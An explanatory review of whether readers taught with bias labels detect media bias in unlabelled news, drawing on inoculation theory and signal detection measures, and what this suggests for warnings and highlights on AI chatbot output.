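# Whether readers trained on labelled bias detect it in unlabelled news, and what this predicts for AI-generated warnings

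## Background on bias labels, inoculation and AI-generated warnings

Media bias is news coverage slanted towards a particular perspective, ideology or result. It can lie in what editors choose to cover or in the wording. A reporter who writes that "a wave of immigrants flooded the country" likens people to a natural disaster without offering any argument about them. Researchers have tried to make such wording easier to notice by adding labels that mark a word, phrase or sentence as biased. Either human experts or software can place these labels.

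Psychologists speak of transfer when people use what they have learned on material that differs from the training material. For example, a reader who has seen loaded phrases underlined in several articles about gun law might then notice phrases they would previously have missed in an unmarked article about abortion. Spinde, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this in *Enhancing Media Literacy*, first teaching readers with labelled sentences and then testing them on plain text about other topics.

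AI chatbots make mistakes, and developers attach warnings to their output, from a line of small print to coloured highlights on doubtful words. Some mistakes will always go without a warning, so here too it matters whether people who have seen many flagged mistakes get better at finding unflagged ones. There is little direct evidence on this, but a good deal of evidence on inoculation, a way of training people to resist manipulation, gives some grounds for a prediction.

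### Labels as aids and labels as training

A bias label can work as an aid, which helps readers detect bias while the label is on the page, or as training, which leaves them better at detecting bias once the label is gone. It can do one without the other. A spelling checker, for example, helps people correct their errors, but many who use one every day still cannot spell words like "accommodate" without it.

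Much of the earlier research on labels tested readers while the labels were visible. Spinde, Jeggle and colleagues (2022), in *How do we raise media bias awareness effectively?*, gave each of 985 Americans one slanted article on gun law or abortion. Some participants saw the biased phrases highlighted, and a short explanation appeared when they moved the cursor over a highlight. For a one-sided term, it read "Language that is skewed by feeling, opinion or taste." These participants rated the article as more biased than participants without the highlights did. The effect was small, with the highlights explaining about 2.5% of the variation in ratings that the experiment's other factors did not explain.

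That result cannot show that anyone learned to detect bias, because participants could see the highlights while reading the article they then rated. Every article was also biased, so readers who had only become more suspicious of everything would have given the same ratings as readers who had become better at detecting bias. Spinde and colleagues raised this second problem themselves, and suggested that later studies try using the highlights to teach readers, who would then read without them.

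### Inoculation

In psychology, inoculation means warning people about manipulation and showing them weakened examples, with refutations, before they encounter full-strength versions. The American psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in the early 1960s by analogy with vaccines. People tend to avoid arguments against their beliefs, so a belief that nobody around them disputes seems healthy but has no defences, like a body raised in a germ-free room.

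McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, tested this on 168 students at the University of Illinois. He picked health beliefs that students took for granted, such as "Everyone should see his doctor at least once a year." Some students first read a refutational defence of about 600 words. It began with a remark that the belief was obviously true but occasionally drew misguided attacks, then named two of the attacking arguments and refuted each in detail. Others read a supportive defence, which only gave reasons for the belief. The students then read an authoritative-sounding attack of the same length, with two arguments against the belief.

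On a 15-point scale of agreement, students who read neither a defence nor an attack averaged 12.44, and those who read only an attack averaged 9.94. Students who read the refutation before the attack averaged 12.16 when the attack used arguments they had already seen refuted, but 9.96 when it used new ones, about the same as students who had read no defence. Students who read both a refutation and a supportive message resisted new arguments better, averaging about 11.2.

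McGuire was surprised that the defence failed against new arguments, because two earlier experiments had found good protection against them. Those experiments had left two days or a week between defence and attack, while this one left no gap. He guessed that a refutation shakes people's confidence and prompts them to look for arguments of their own, which takes time. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

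McGuire also found that the supportive message raised agreement more than any other defence when no attack followed, to 13.48, but helped least when one did. He concluded that the immediate effect of a treatment is a poor guide to the resistance it leaves behind. The same caution applies to bias labels, because a reader's accuracy with the labels showing may be a poor predictor of the same reader's accuracy without them.

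Later researchers settled on a standard method, described in *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* (van der Linden, Roozenbeek and Compton, 2020). They warn people that an attack is coming, then refute the misleading argument before people meet it at full strength. In an experiment on climate change, for instance, researchers warned participants that some political actors try to mislead the public, then gave them facts and arguments against the misleading claim. The refutation weakens the misleading argument, while the forewarning is meant to create threat. In this literature, threat means a person's recognition that their own position is vulnerable, which gives them a motive to defend it.

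It is uncertain how much of inoculation's effect comes from threat. McGuire never measured threat, and later attempts to do so gave conflicting results, according to Henderson and Pallett in *Inoculation Theory As A Design Approach To Game-Based Misinformation Interventions*. A 2026 review, *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory*, treats threat as a threshold, where people need enough of it to trigger their defences but more brings no further benefit. On that view, threat also separates inoculation from ordinary literacy training, although a forewarning is only one way to produce it.

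Inoculation can be passive, where people read or watch refutations prepared by someone else, or active, where they produce the material themselves. McGuire had people write their own counterarguments. The best-known modern example of active inoculation is *Bad News*, a browser game in which players act as producers of fake news and learn six common misinformation techniques by using them. Many researchers expect the active form to work better because it demands more thought, but Henderson and Pallett note evidence on both sides.

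McGuire's inoculations protected single beliefs against particular arguments. Much recent work is instead technique-based, inoculating people against a method of manipulation, such as emotional language or fake experts, wherever it appears. Nobody can refute every false claim in advance, but the methods are few, so one lesson might work against thousands of claims. Researchers use the term cross-protection when resistance extends to claims or techniques that the inoculation did not cover.

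The usual estimate of how well inoculation works comes from *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory* (2010), in which John Banas and Stephen Rains pooled the experiments. Inoculated people resisted persuasion more than people who had no treatment, with an average effect of d = 0.43. The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of scores within a group. If scores on a resistance test had a standard deviation of 10 points, a d of 0.43 would mean a gap of 4.3 points. With bell-shaped scores, the average inoculated person would be more resistant than about two thirds of untreated people, which is a useful effect but leaves a great deal of overlap between the groups.

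The figure measures how well people held on to their opinions under attack, not how well they told faulty items from sound ones, which is what labels are meant to help readers do. A more recent meta-analysis covers misinformation specifically, but *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation* (Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 2025) raised serious doubts about its reliability.

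### How a label compares with an inoculation

A bare label, such as yellow highlighting on a sentence, gives readers an example of bias and shows exactly where it is. In one respect this is more than most inoculations offer, because the example comes from real news and has not been weakened.

Highlights mostly lack the other parts of inoculation. A yellow highlight gives no refutation, so the reader has to work out which word is loaded, why, and how a neutral writer would have put it. It also creates little sense of threat, because a reader can accept it as a comment on the text without feeling at risk of being misled. The explanations that Spinde and colleagues attached to their highlights in 2022 go some way towards a refutation. In the same experiment they gave some participants a forewarning, which began, "Beware of biased news coverage. Read consciously. Don't be fooled." It also raised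 ratings of bias, though less than the highlights did. The two effects were additive, with no sign that the forewarning strengthened the effect of the highlights, as it should have if highlights need a sense of threat to work. But the experiment tested aids rather than retention, and threat may matter more for what people retain.

Classic inoculation also differs from bias training in its aim, which is to protect a belief that the person already holds and wants to keep. A reader learning about loaded language has no belief to defend, and may even agree with the article's slant. Technique-based inoculation is more similar to bias training because it also teaches people to recognise a pattern.

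In the inoculation research, McGuire's students resisted the arguments they had seen refuted but were persuaded by new ones. If bias labels work the same way, a reader who has seen "flooded" and "swarm" labelled would spot those metaphors again but miss a slur of a different kind. The analogy might fail, though, because a reader may draw a general rule from a set of labelled examples, which a student who reads two refutations does not do. The prediction can only be tested by giving unlabelled text to readers who have already seen labels.

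### Warnings on AI output

A flag is a warning or highlight that a model attaches to an AI system's output to mark a possible failure. With large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, people worry most about hallucination, where the model presents a false or unsupported statement as fact. There are three main kinds of flag.

An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns each a probability. Uncertainty highlights colour the words with the lowest probabilities. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, coloured a token red when the logarithm of its probability fell below −1 (a probability of about 37%) and pink when it fell below −0.5 (about 61%). These highlights show uncertainty about which word to use, which is different from uncertainty about a fact. A harmless word may be highlighted because a synonym was about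 as likely, while a wrong date may have a high probability and go unmarked. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared highlights on words with uncertainty scores for each step of the reasoning and with a single score for the whole answer.

Error notes come from a second model that checks the first model's output. A user who asks for a summary of a legal dispute might find the note "The judgment cited here does not appear to exist" beside one of the sentences. Error notes are the only flags that routinely include a reason, which makes them the closest to a refutation. The second model can also be wrong.

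General disclaimers are the simplest and most common type of warning. Bo and colleagues used one that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem" and showed it under every answer, whether right or wrong. Of the three parts of inoculation (forewarning, example and refutation), a disclaimer provides only the forewarning and a highlight provides only the example.

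These flags have had modest results as aids. Bo and colleagues had 400 people answer difficult questions alone and then again with advice from an LLM. On logic problems from the American law school admission test, the disclaimer helped them follow good advice and reject bad advice. The highlights made them warier of bad advice but did not reliably improve the balance between following good advice and rejecting bad advice. On a second task, estimating the number of beans in a jar, neither flag improved that balance. In the study by Villavicencio and colleagues, 192 people answered hard medical questions, and highlights on single words made them agree with the model more often, even though the highlights were meant as warnings. None of the three levels of detail reliably improved accuracy. Both studies tested people while the flags were on the screen, so they don't show what users could do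 afterwards.

### Five distances of transfer

Whether training carries over to a test depends on how much the test differs from the lesson, and the two can differ in at least five ways.

| Distance | Example in news | Example in AI output |
|---|---|---|
| New topic | From labels on gun law to a plain article on abortion | From flagged medical answers to legal ones |
| New technique | From loaded adjectives to fake experts | From invented references to faulty arithmetic |
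| New format | From single sentences to whole articles or videos | From short answers to long reports or computer code |
| Unprompted use | From a survey that asks about bias to ordinary scrolling | From a test that asks for errors to ordinary work |
| Delay | From the same session to weeks later | From the day of the training to weeks after the flags have gone |

Evidence that inoculation carries over to new topics, to unprompted use or across a delay is weak evidence that it does so in the other two cases. *Examining the Blanket of Protection Conferred by Inoculation* (2016) is fairly encouraging about new topics, since inoculated people also resisted attacks on two of three subjects that the treatment had not mentioned. Unprompted use looks harder. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025)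 point out that there is substantial evidence that inoculated people recognise a technique when a researcher asks them about it, but much less that they notice it unprompted. Van der Linden and colleagues report that the effect of *Bad News* can last for months, and the conditions tested included regular "booster" sessions.

Most experiments cover only one or two of these distances. In the first of two experiments by Spinde and colleagues (2024), people rated single sentences for bias in both phases of a 12-minute survey. The topics changed between phases, but the format and prompting hardly did, and little time passed.

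### Measuring detection

A person who judges whether a sentence is biased can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. A hit is a biased sentence that the person calls biased, and a miss is a biased sentence that the person lets pass. A false alarm is a neutral sentence that the person calls biased. A correct rejection is a neutral sentence that the person leaves alone. The same terms apply to errors in AI output. (Some research on fake news has them the other way round. For Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, a hit is a real story that the reader calls real.)

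Hits alone prove little, because anyone can catch every biased sentence by calling all sentences biased. Signal detection theory, which began in research on perception, therefore separates two quantities. Sensitivity is how well a person tells faulty items from sound ones. Response bias is the person's general readiness to say "faulty", whether or not it is true. The formulas are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

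c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

Here d′ measures sensitivity and is unrelated to the d in Banas and Rains. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0, 0.8 becomes 0.84 and 0.2 becomes −0.84. The quantity c measures response bias, and a lower value means a reader is more ready to say "faulty".

Computer scientists more often use the F1 score, which combines the share of faulty items caught with the share of accusations that are right:

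F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP (true positives) is the number of hits, FP (false positives) is the number of false alarms, and FN (false negatives) is the number of misses. F1 ranges from 0 to 1.

On a test of 10 biased and 10 neutral sentences, a reader might change in either of two ways after training.

| Reader | Hits (of 10) | False alarms (of 10) | d′ | c | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5 | 2 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
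| After, only more suspicious | 8 | 5 | 0.84 | −0.42 | 0.70 |
| After, more perceptive | 8 | 2 | 1.68 | 0 | 0.80 |

The suspicious reader correctly labels three more biased sentences than the careful reader in the first row, but also wrongly labels three more neutral ones as biased. F1 rises from 0.59 to 0.70 even though sensitivity is unchanged. A reader who called all 20 sentences biased would score 0.67, also higher than the careful reader. Spinde and colleagues scored their readers by F1, so a higher score in their study could reflect more suspicion rather than better detection. The same doubt applies to inoculation. *Re-examining the bad news game* cites reanalyses in which the game mostly made players more suspicious without making them better at telling true news from false.

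Many studies of misinformation instead report discernment, the difference between a person's average ratings of sound and faulty items. With yes-or-no answers, this is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is 0.3 for the first two readers and 0.6 for the third. Discernment ranks these three readers correctly, but it depends on how readily a reader calls sentences biased as well as on sensitivity. A still more suspicious reader with the same d′ as the first two, 0.84, who caught 90% of the biased sentences would also label 67% of the neutral ones biased, and discernment would drop to 0.23.

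F1 also depends on the base rate, the share of all items that are faulty. If the same readers judged 100 sentences of which only 10 were biased, with the same hit and false-alarm rates, the reader before training would score 0.30 and the suspicious one 0.25. Becoming more suspicious raised F1 in the first test but would lower it in this one, even though d′ is 0.84 for both readers in both tests.

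## The experiments that moved readers from labelled to unlabelled news

In two experiments, Spinde and colleagues removed the bias labels before testing what readers had learned. In Study 1, people judged single sentences, and in Study 2 they searched a whole article for biased wording. The researchers collected the data in November 2021 and January 2022, circulated a preprint in 2024 and published a fuller version in 2025. In both studies, readers who had seen labels later scored higher on unlabelled text than readers who had not. But the best-known figures from Study 1 overstate the benefit that remained without labels, because they include scores from when the labels were still visible.

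### Who decided what counts as biased

The sentences in Study 1 came from a dataset called BABE ("Bias Annotations By Experts"), which also supplied the human labels and the answer key. In *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE*, Spinde, Plank and colleagues (2022) describe gathering 3,700 sentences on 12 controversial topics from 14 American news outlets. Their experts were master's students with at least six months' experience working on media bias. The students followed detailed guidelines, and for the first three weeks they met weekly to defend their judgments. Five of them judged every sentence, and the majority view became the label. About 49% of the sentences were labelled biased.

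Even trained annotators often disagreed. The five students reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Untrained crowdworkers had reached 0.21 on an earlier dataset that supplied 1,700 of the sentences. If annotators call about half of all sentences biased, an alpha of 0.40 means that two randomly chosen annotators will disagree on about 30% of sentences.

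A "correct" answer in Study 1 is therefore one that matches the majority view of a small panel of trained annotators. When the panel split three to two, a reader who agreed with the two was marked wrong.

Spinde and colleagues noticed that the student annotators read the news more critically even after the project ended, which is a small hint that labelling can teach. Nobody measured this, and each student had judged at least 1,700 sentences and discussed many of them with colleagues, whereas readers in Study 1 saw 23 sentences in the teaching phase.

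### Study 1: 23 sentences with labels, then 23 without

Spinde and colleagues recruited 512 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and kept the 470 who passed checks on attention, speed and consistency. Participants first read a short introduction to biased wording, with examples of loaded sentences beside neutral versions. They then rated 23 sentences in the teaching phase and 23 new ones in the test phase. One sentence described the politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as "highlighting the evils of wealth inequality". For each sentence, participants rated their agreement with the statement "In my opinion, this sentence is biased" on a six-point scale, and the researchers reduced each answer to a yes or a no.

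The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups, which differed only in the teaching phase. One group saw a yellow highlight on every sentence that BABE's annotators had labelled biased. Another saw the highlight on sentences that an AI classifier had labelled biased. The control group saw no highlights. No group saw highlights in the test phase. The researchers calculated an F1 score for each person in each phase, treating the human labels as correct.

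| Comparison | Both phases together | Teaching phase (labels visible) | Test phase (labels gone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels against no labels | d = 0.42 (p < .001) | d = 0.49 (p < .001) | d = 0.25 (p = .023) |
| AI labels against no labels | d = 0.23 (p = .039) | d ≈ 0.20 (by subtraction) | d = 0.21 (p = .077) |
| Human labels against AI labels | d ≈ 0.19 (by subtraction) | d = 0.29 (p = .005) | d = 0.04 (p = .96) |

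The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the labels had no effect. Researchers conventionally look for a value below .05.

Only the last column shows what people learned. Human labels gave a benefit of 0.25, so if scores are bell-shaped, the average reader taught with them would outscore about 60% of the control group. AI labels gave almost as large a benefit, 0.21. Human labels look almost twice as effective as AI labels in the pooled figures that Spinde and colleagues give in their abstract, 0.42 and 0.23.

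The AI result misses the usual .05 threshold, with a p-value of .077 after correction for three comparisons and about .026 without it. This is suggestive evidence that AI labels had a small benefit, which a larger study could easily confirm or fail to find.

The results also don't establish that human and AI labels teach equally well. Spinde and colleagues' 2024 preprint omits the direct comparison between them in the test phase, but the published version includes it. The difference was tiny, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −0.14 to 0.22. Human labels could therefore be better than AI labels by nearly as much as the whole benefit measured for human labels, or AI labels could be slightly better.

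These d values may all be a little low because they match a shortcut formula intended for experiments with two groups. If the three groups were about equal in size, the usual formula gives about 0.30 for human labels and 0.25 for AI labels in the test phase. The order of the results stays the same.

### Why human labels did so well while they were visible

In the teaching phase, the highlights shown to the human-label group matched the correct answers, so a participant could have scored perfectly without reading the sentences, by answering "biased" whenever a highlight appeared. In the AI-label group, the same strategy would have reproduced all the classifier's mistakes. The control group couldn't use it because they saw no highlights.

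Scores in the teaching phase therefore reflect both how well people judged the sentences and how far they followed the highlights. Spinde and colleagues acknowledge this and call the human-label group's advantage in that phase unsurprising. But the pooled figures average the two phases, so the 0.42 includes the advantage of seeing the answers.

Once the highlights disappeared, the human-label group's lead over the control group fell by about half, from 0.49 to 0.25. The AI-label group's lead stayed at about 0.2. The simplest explanation is that both kinds of label taught readers a similar amount, and that readers could also copy correct answers from the human labels while they were visible.

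The answer key may have slightly favoured the human-label group in the test phase too, because the same five annotators had judged both sets of sentences. If they tended to call sarcasm biased but let exaggeration pass, a reader who picked up this habit in the teaching phase would score higher in the test phase, even if other careful judges drew the line elsewhere. The classifier had also learned from BABE's labels, so its highlights probably passed on some of the same habits. Scoring the test answers against a new panel's labels would show how much of the benefit depends on the original annotators.

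### What the control group's improvement means

The control group's F1 scores rose by d = 0.21 from the teaching phase to the test phase, although its members never saw a label. The AI-label group's scores rose by d = 0.22, while the human-label group's scores hardly changed (d = 0.03).

Spinde and colleagues suggest that the control group learned by doing the task. After rating 23 sentences for bias, people may pay closer attention to wording and apply a more consistent standard. The control group had also read the introduction, which included pairs of loaded and neutral sentences.

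The test sentences may also have been easier. Everyone saw the same 23 sentences first and the same 23 second, so a difference in difficulty would look like learning. Giving half the participants the two sets in reverse order would have separated the two explanations. F1 can also rise when people simply call more sentences biased. The wording "In my opinion, this sentence is biased" may have encouraged this, and the researchers concede that it could have led people to expect bias.

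The evidence for AI labels is that the AI-label group scored higher than the control group in both phases. The group's gain of 0.22 between phases, whatever the cause, is not evidence that labels work, because the control group saw no labels and gained just as much.

The human-label group's flat scores don't show that its members failed to learn, either. They scored about as well on unlabelled sentences as they had when labels showed them the answers. Practice or easier sentences, together with anything they had learned from the labels, made up for losing those answers.

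### How often the classifier was wrong

The AI labels came from a version of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, which the researchers had trained on biased and neutral news and then on the BABE dataset. It reached an F1 score of 0.814 in tests across BABE. Spinde and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.733 on the 23 selected sentences in Study 1, with 5 misses and 8 false alarms.

Those numbers cannot all be right. Thirteen errors among 23 sentences would leave room for at most 10 hits, and the highest possible F1 score would be:

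F1 = (2 × 10) / (2 × 10 + 8 + 5) = 20/33 ≈ 0.61

With 13 errors, an F1 score close to 0.733 requires 18 hits:

F1 = (2 × 18) / (2 × 18 + 8 + 5) = 36/49 ≈ 0.735

The 18 hits and 5 misses add up to 23 biased sentences, half of the 46 sentences in the two phases combined. Spinde and colleagues say they chose equal numbers of biased and neutral sentences, so the error counts almost certainly cover all 46. The remaining gap of 0.002 in the F1 score may be a mistake.

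On this reading, the classifier classified 33 of the 46 sentences correctly, or 72%. It flagged 78% of the biased sentences and wrongly flagged 35% of the neutral ones. But readers saw its labels only on the 23 teaching sentences. If the errors were spread evenly across the two phases, six or seven of those labels were wrong. If all 13 errors were in the teaching phase, more than half of the labels were wrong, and it would be very surprising if the group learned anything useful from them.

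The exact number affects what Study 1 implies about learning from faulty labels. Spinde and colleagues state that all their data are on the Open Science Framework, a public repository, so counting the classifier's labels there should give the number.

### Study 2: from labelled articles to an unlabelled one

Single sentences are an easy test because the reader knows where to look and has to give an answer each time. In a whole article, readers must decide for themselves which passages to examine closely. In Study 2, 846 Americans learned from labelled articles and then marked the bias in an unlabelled one.

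Spinde and colleagues recruited 1,121 people and excluded about a quarter for incomplete answers, failed attention checks, implausible speed or suspicious answers. A technical error brought in about three times as many people as planned. They kept the extra data and report that the planned sample was indistinguishable from the larger one.

They combined three kinds of label in 12 ways. One combination had no labels at all and served as the control condition.

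| Label in the teaching phase | How it looked | Effect on F1 once the labels were gone |
|---|---|---|
| Biased phrase | Underlined words | Clear improvement, with or without sentence labels |
| Biased sentence, simple | Grey background | Improvement (d = 0.51), but only without phrase labels |
| Biased sentence, advanced | Grey background, with a neutral rewording on request | Improvement (d = 0.47), but only without phrase labels |
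| Politicised phrase | Dotted underline, with the phrase's left or right leaning on request | Slight decline |

Two human raters chose the biased phrases and sentences, following BABE's guidelines. The politicised phrases came from an earlier machine-learning analysis of the news. A phrase could be politicised, biased or both.

Participants began with two labelled articles about Aung San Suu Kyi, the deposed leader of Myanmar, which showed them how the labels worked. They then read two articles about the trial of Kyle Rittenhouse, an American teenager who had shot three men during unrest in Wisconsin. The researchers had edited these so that about 3%, 7% or 10% of the words were biased, and participants had to decide which was more biased. Altogether, each person read around 2,300 words in the teaching phase.

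Before the test, everyone practised marking biased words in a short article about the closure of a Hong Kong news site. They then read an unlabelled 626-word article about the launch of the James Webb Space Telescope and double-clicked any phrase they thought was biased. The researchers scored the answers by sentence, not by phrase.

They chose a telescope as the topic because few people have strong political feelings about telescopes. The article still had 9.25% of its words classed as biased, close to the highest level in the Rittenhouse articles. In science news, though, much of that wording is probably enthusiasm. Readers who had learned from coverage of a coup and a murder trial had to recognise bias in a very different tone. This makes it a harder test of transfer than Study 1, where the sentences were new but came from the same pool of controversial American topics.

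Phrase labels had the largest effect, explaining about 5% of the variation in scores left unexplained by the other factors, compared with about 1% for sentence labels. Sentence labels worked well alone but added almost nothing when phrase labels were also present (d = 0.03 for the simple version and 0.06 for the advanced one). Together, the published comparisons imply that phrase labels alone raised scores by roughly d = 0.75 over no bias labels, and sentence labels alone by about 0.5.

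A likely reason is that an underline shows readers exactly which words are biased. With a grey background, they have to work that out themselves and may pick the wrong word.

In Study 2, readers with access to neutral rewordings did no better than readers who saw only a grey background. This is surprising because a rewording, which shows how a fair writer would have made the same point, is the closest thing in the study to the refutation in an inoculation. However, the rewordings appeared only when someone clicked on a sentence, so many participants may never have read them. The result is weak evidence about refutations, but it suggests that designers shouldn't rely on readers to open an optional explanation.

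Spinde and colleagues report gains of up to 0.08 in F1, which they call a medium-sized effect. In an article with 10 biased sentences, a reader who catches five and wrongly marks two neutral ones scores 0.59. Catching one more biased sentence raises the score to 0.67, so the largest reported gain is equivalent to catching about one extra sentence in such an article. Some of the gain could also come from readers marking more sentences, since people who can mark as few as they like tend to miss many biased ones.

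Spinde and colleagues write that the answer key for the telescope article came from BABE, but BABE's sentences date from January 2017 to June 2020, and the telescope was launched in December 2021. Most likely, the two raters who had labelled the teaching articles also labelled this one, using BABE's guidelines. If so, readers in Study 2, like those in Study 1, earned points for agreeing with the people whose labels they had just studied, and Study 2 had only two such raters.

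The reported statistics also contain a small error. For the interaction between phrase and sentence labels, Spinde and colleagues give F = 4.16 and p = .002, but that F corresponds to a p-value of about .016. The interaction is significant at the .05 level either way.

### Political labels and political readers

Political labels helped readers while they were visible but slightly lowered their scores afterwards. When participants compared the two Rittenhouse articles, 70.8% of those who saw political labels correctly picked the more biased one, against 62.7% of those who did not. No other label reliably affected this choice. Participants who saw no labels at all were right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. On the unlabelled telescope article, participants who had seen political labels scored slightly lower than those who had not (p = .042).

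Phrase labels showed the opposite pattern, giving no reliable help when readers compared the labelled articles but the most help when they searched the unlabelled one. The two tasks were different, so removing the labels may not be the only reason for the reversal. Still, the result fits McGuire's warning about judging a treatment by its immediate effect. Anyone who chose a label design by how well readers performed with the labels showing would have missed the one that helped most in the unlabelled article.

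Spinde and colleagues suspect that political labels remind people of their own allegiances. The labels may also teach readers to look for partisan vocabulary instead of bias. A phrase can be typical of left-wing or right-wing news without being unfair, and an article about a telescope will contain few such phrases.

Spinde and colleagues had already found, in their 2022 experiment with highlighted articles, that a bar below the article showing its political position had no reliable effect on how biased people thought it was. People saw less bias in articles from their own side, and this effect accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings not explained by other factors, compared with 2.5% for the highlights. The highlights did not reduce this partisan gap or change people's opinions on gun law or abortion.

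The later experiments had mixed results on whether labels work equally well for readers of different politics. In Study 1, Spinde and colleagues found no reliable difference. In Study 2, phrase labels still worked after the researchers accounted for political orientation, but sentence labels were less effective for more conservative readers. For readers in the political centre, the effect of sentence labels was not statistically reliable (p = .353). The sample leaned liberal, averaging −17.5 on a scale from −50 (very liberal) to 50 (very conservative), so the overall benefit of sentence labels probably came mostly from liberal readers.

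More conservative participants also scored lower on the telescope article overall, although political orientation explained less than 1% of the variation. Because the score measures agreement with the raters, the experiment cannot show whether these participants were worse at noticing loaded language or had a different idea of what counts as loaded.

A smaller experiment, which used a lesson instead of labels, also found that the effect differed by the outlets' politics. Jones (2023), in *Effects of Interventions on Bias Detection*, gave 88 Californian students either a lesson of about 530 words on biased wording or a text of the same length on the history of the media. Both groups then rated 24 unlabelled headlines from 1 (not biased) to 7 (biased). Students who had the lesson rated headlines from right-wing outlets as slightly more biased than the other group did (5.66 against 5.45) and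 headlines from centrist outlets as less biased (2.55 against 2.98). The two groups rated headlines from left-wing outlets almost the same (4.08 against 4.06).

The lower bias ratings for centrist headlines are encouraging, because students who had only become more suspicious would have rated those headlines as more biased. But nearly two thirds of the students were Democrats and only 7% were Republicans, which may be why the lesson raised ratings for only one side. Jones also classified headlines by the outlet's reputation, so a fair headline from a partisan website still counted as biased.

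### What the two studies did not test

No one in these experiments learned from AI labels and then read a whole unlabelled article. The AI labels appeared only in Study 1, on single sentences, and the bias labels in Study 2 came from human raters. The experiments therefore don't show whether AI phrase labels would work for articles, even though AI labels did about as well as human labels on sentences and human phrase labels worked for articles.

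Finding the biased words in a sentence is harder for a machine than deciding whether the sentence is biased. Spinde and colleagues cite an F1 score of 0.43 for an earlier tool that looked for biased words, while their own best sentence classifier reached 0.804. The earlier tool used simpler methods, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. The difference still matters because phrase labels are useful for their precision, and underlining the wrong word could teach readers a false rule.

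All 846 participants in Study 2 took the test on the same article. The large sample makes the result reliable for that article but does not show how much it would vary with others. Phrase labels might help more with an article whose bias lies in a few colourful adjectives than with one that misleads by omission. Using a dozen test articles with 70 readers each would have given a better idea of how widely the training applies.

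Both studies also tested people in the same session as the teaching. Spinde and colleagues say they did not examine how long the effect lasts. A reader who still remembers the underlined words from a few minutes earlier has an advantage that may be gone by the next day.

The data predate ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. The classifier in Study 1 was far smaller than the models behind today's chatbots and could only sort sentences into biased and neutral. A current model can underline the exact words that are biased, explain what is wrong with them and answer a reader's questions about the label. The results for AI labels therefore come from an early and very limited system. A modern one could train readers considerably better, but it could also be more persuasive when it is wrong.

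## Whether training improves detection or only raises suspicion

Readers who had seen bias labels later scored higher on unlabelled text, but their F1 scores do not show how much of the improvement came from better judgment rather than greater suspicion. Inoculation researchers, who have much more data, have debated the same question since 2023 without settling it.

### How suspicion alone can raise a score

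When half the items in a test are faulty, the formula for F1 simplifies to:

F1 = 2H / (1 + H + F)

H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. The three readers below all have a d′ of 1, so they are equally good at telling biased sentences from neutral ones. They differ only in how readily they call a sentence biased.

| Reader | Hits | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 16% | 0.60 |
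| Neutral | 69% | 31% | 0.69 |
| Suspicious | 84% | 50% | 0.72 |

A reader with this d′ can reach an F1 of at most about 0.72 by changing their threshold. Becoming more suspicious can therefore raise F1 only a little for a reader who starts out neutral, but more for one who starts out cautious.

Readers in Study 2 could mark as few phrases as they liked, so they probably started out cautious. If half the sentences were biased, a move from cautious to neutral would raise F1 by 0.09, enough to explain the labels' entire gain of up to 0.08. This shift was probably smaller in Study 1, because readers had to judge every sentence. But the human labels in Study 1 marked about half the sentences as biased, so a reader who had expected bias in one sentence out of five would have learned to expect it in half of them. That would have helped on the test, where about half the sentences were also biased.

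Training may only have raised readers' suspicion, but nobody has shown that it did. Phrase labels helped more than sentence labels in Study 2, which is easier to explain if readers learned what biased wording looks like, although the phrase labels' underlining may also arouse more suspicion than the sentence labels' grey background. Anyone with the raw answers could find out by counting each group's hits and false alarms separately. Study 1 allows an even better test because readers answered on a six-point scale.

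### ROC analysis

That test uses the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a tool of signal detection theory that owes its name to research on radar operators. Suppose people rate news stories from 1 (not at all reliable) to 7 (very reliable). A researcher could treat only a rating of 1 as a verdict of "fake", or ratings of 1 and 2, and so on up the scale. Each cut-off gives its own hit rate and false-alarm rate. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, modelled this for imaginary readers with a d′ of 1. Their figures, turned round so that a hit is a fake story called fake, are:

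| Ratings that count as "fake" | Fake stories caught | True stories wrongly called fake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 1 to 2 | 16% | 2% |
| 1 to 3 | 50% | 16% |
| 1 to 4 | 84% | 50% |
| 1 to 5 | 98% | 84% |
| 1 to 6 | 99.9% | 98% |

These points form a curve on a graph with false alarms along the bottom and hits up the side. Guessing produces a straight diagonal line, because people who guess are just as likely to call a true story fake as they are to call a fake story fake. The better people are at telling the two apart, the further the curve bows towards the top left corner.

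The usual summary is the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgment. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen fake story gets a lower rating than a randomly chosen true one, counting ties as half. For the readers in the table, it is about 0.74. Becoming more suspicious moves readers along the same curve and barely changes the area, while becoming more perceptive moves them to a higher curve and increases it.

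Discernment, which compares average ratings, is much less stable. The readers in the table have a discernment score of 1.00. It rose to 1.18 when Higham and colleagues made the readers more suspicious, and to 2.18 when they instead had the readers give mostly 1s and 7s. The readers' ability to tell true from fake did not change, and the AUC varied by only 0.019.

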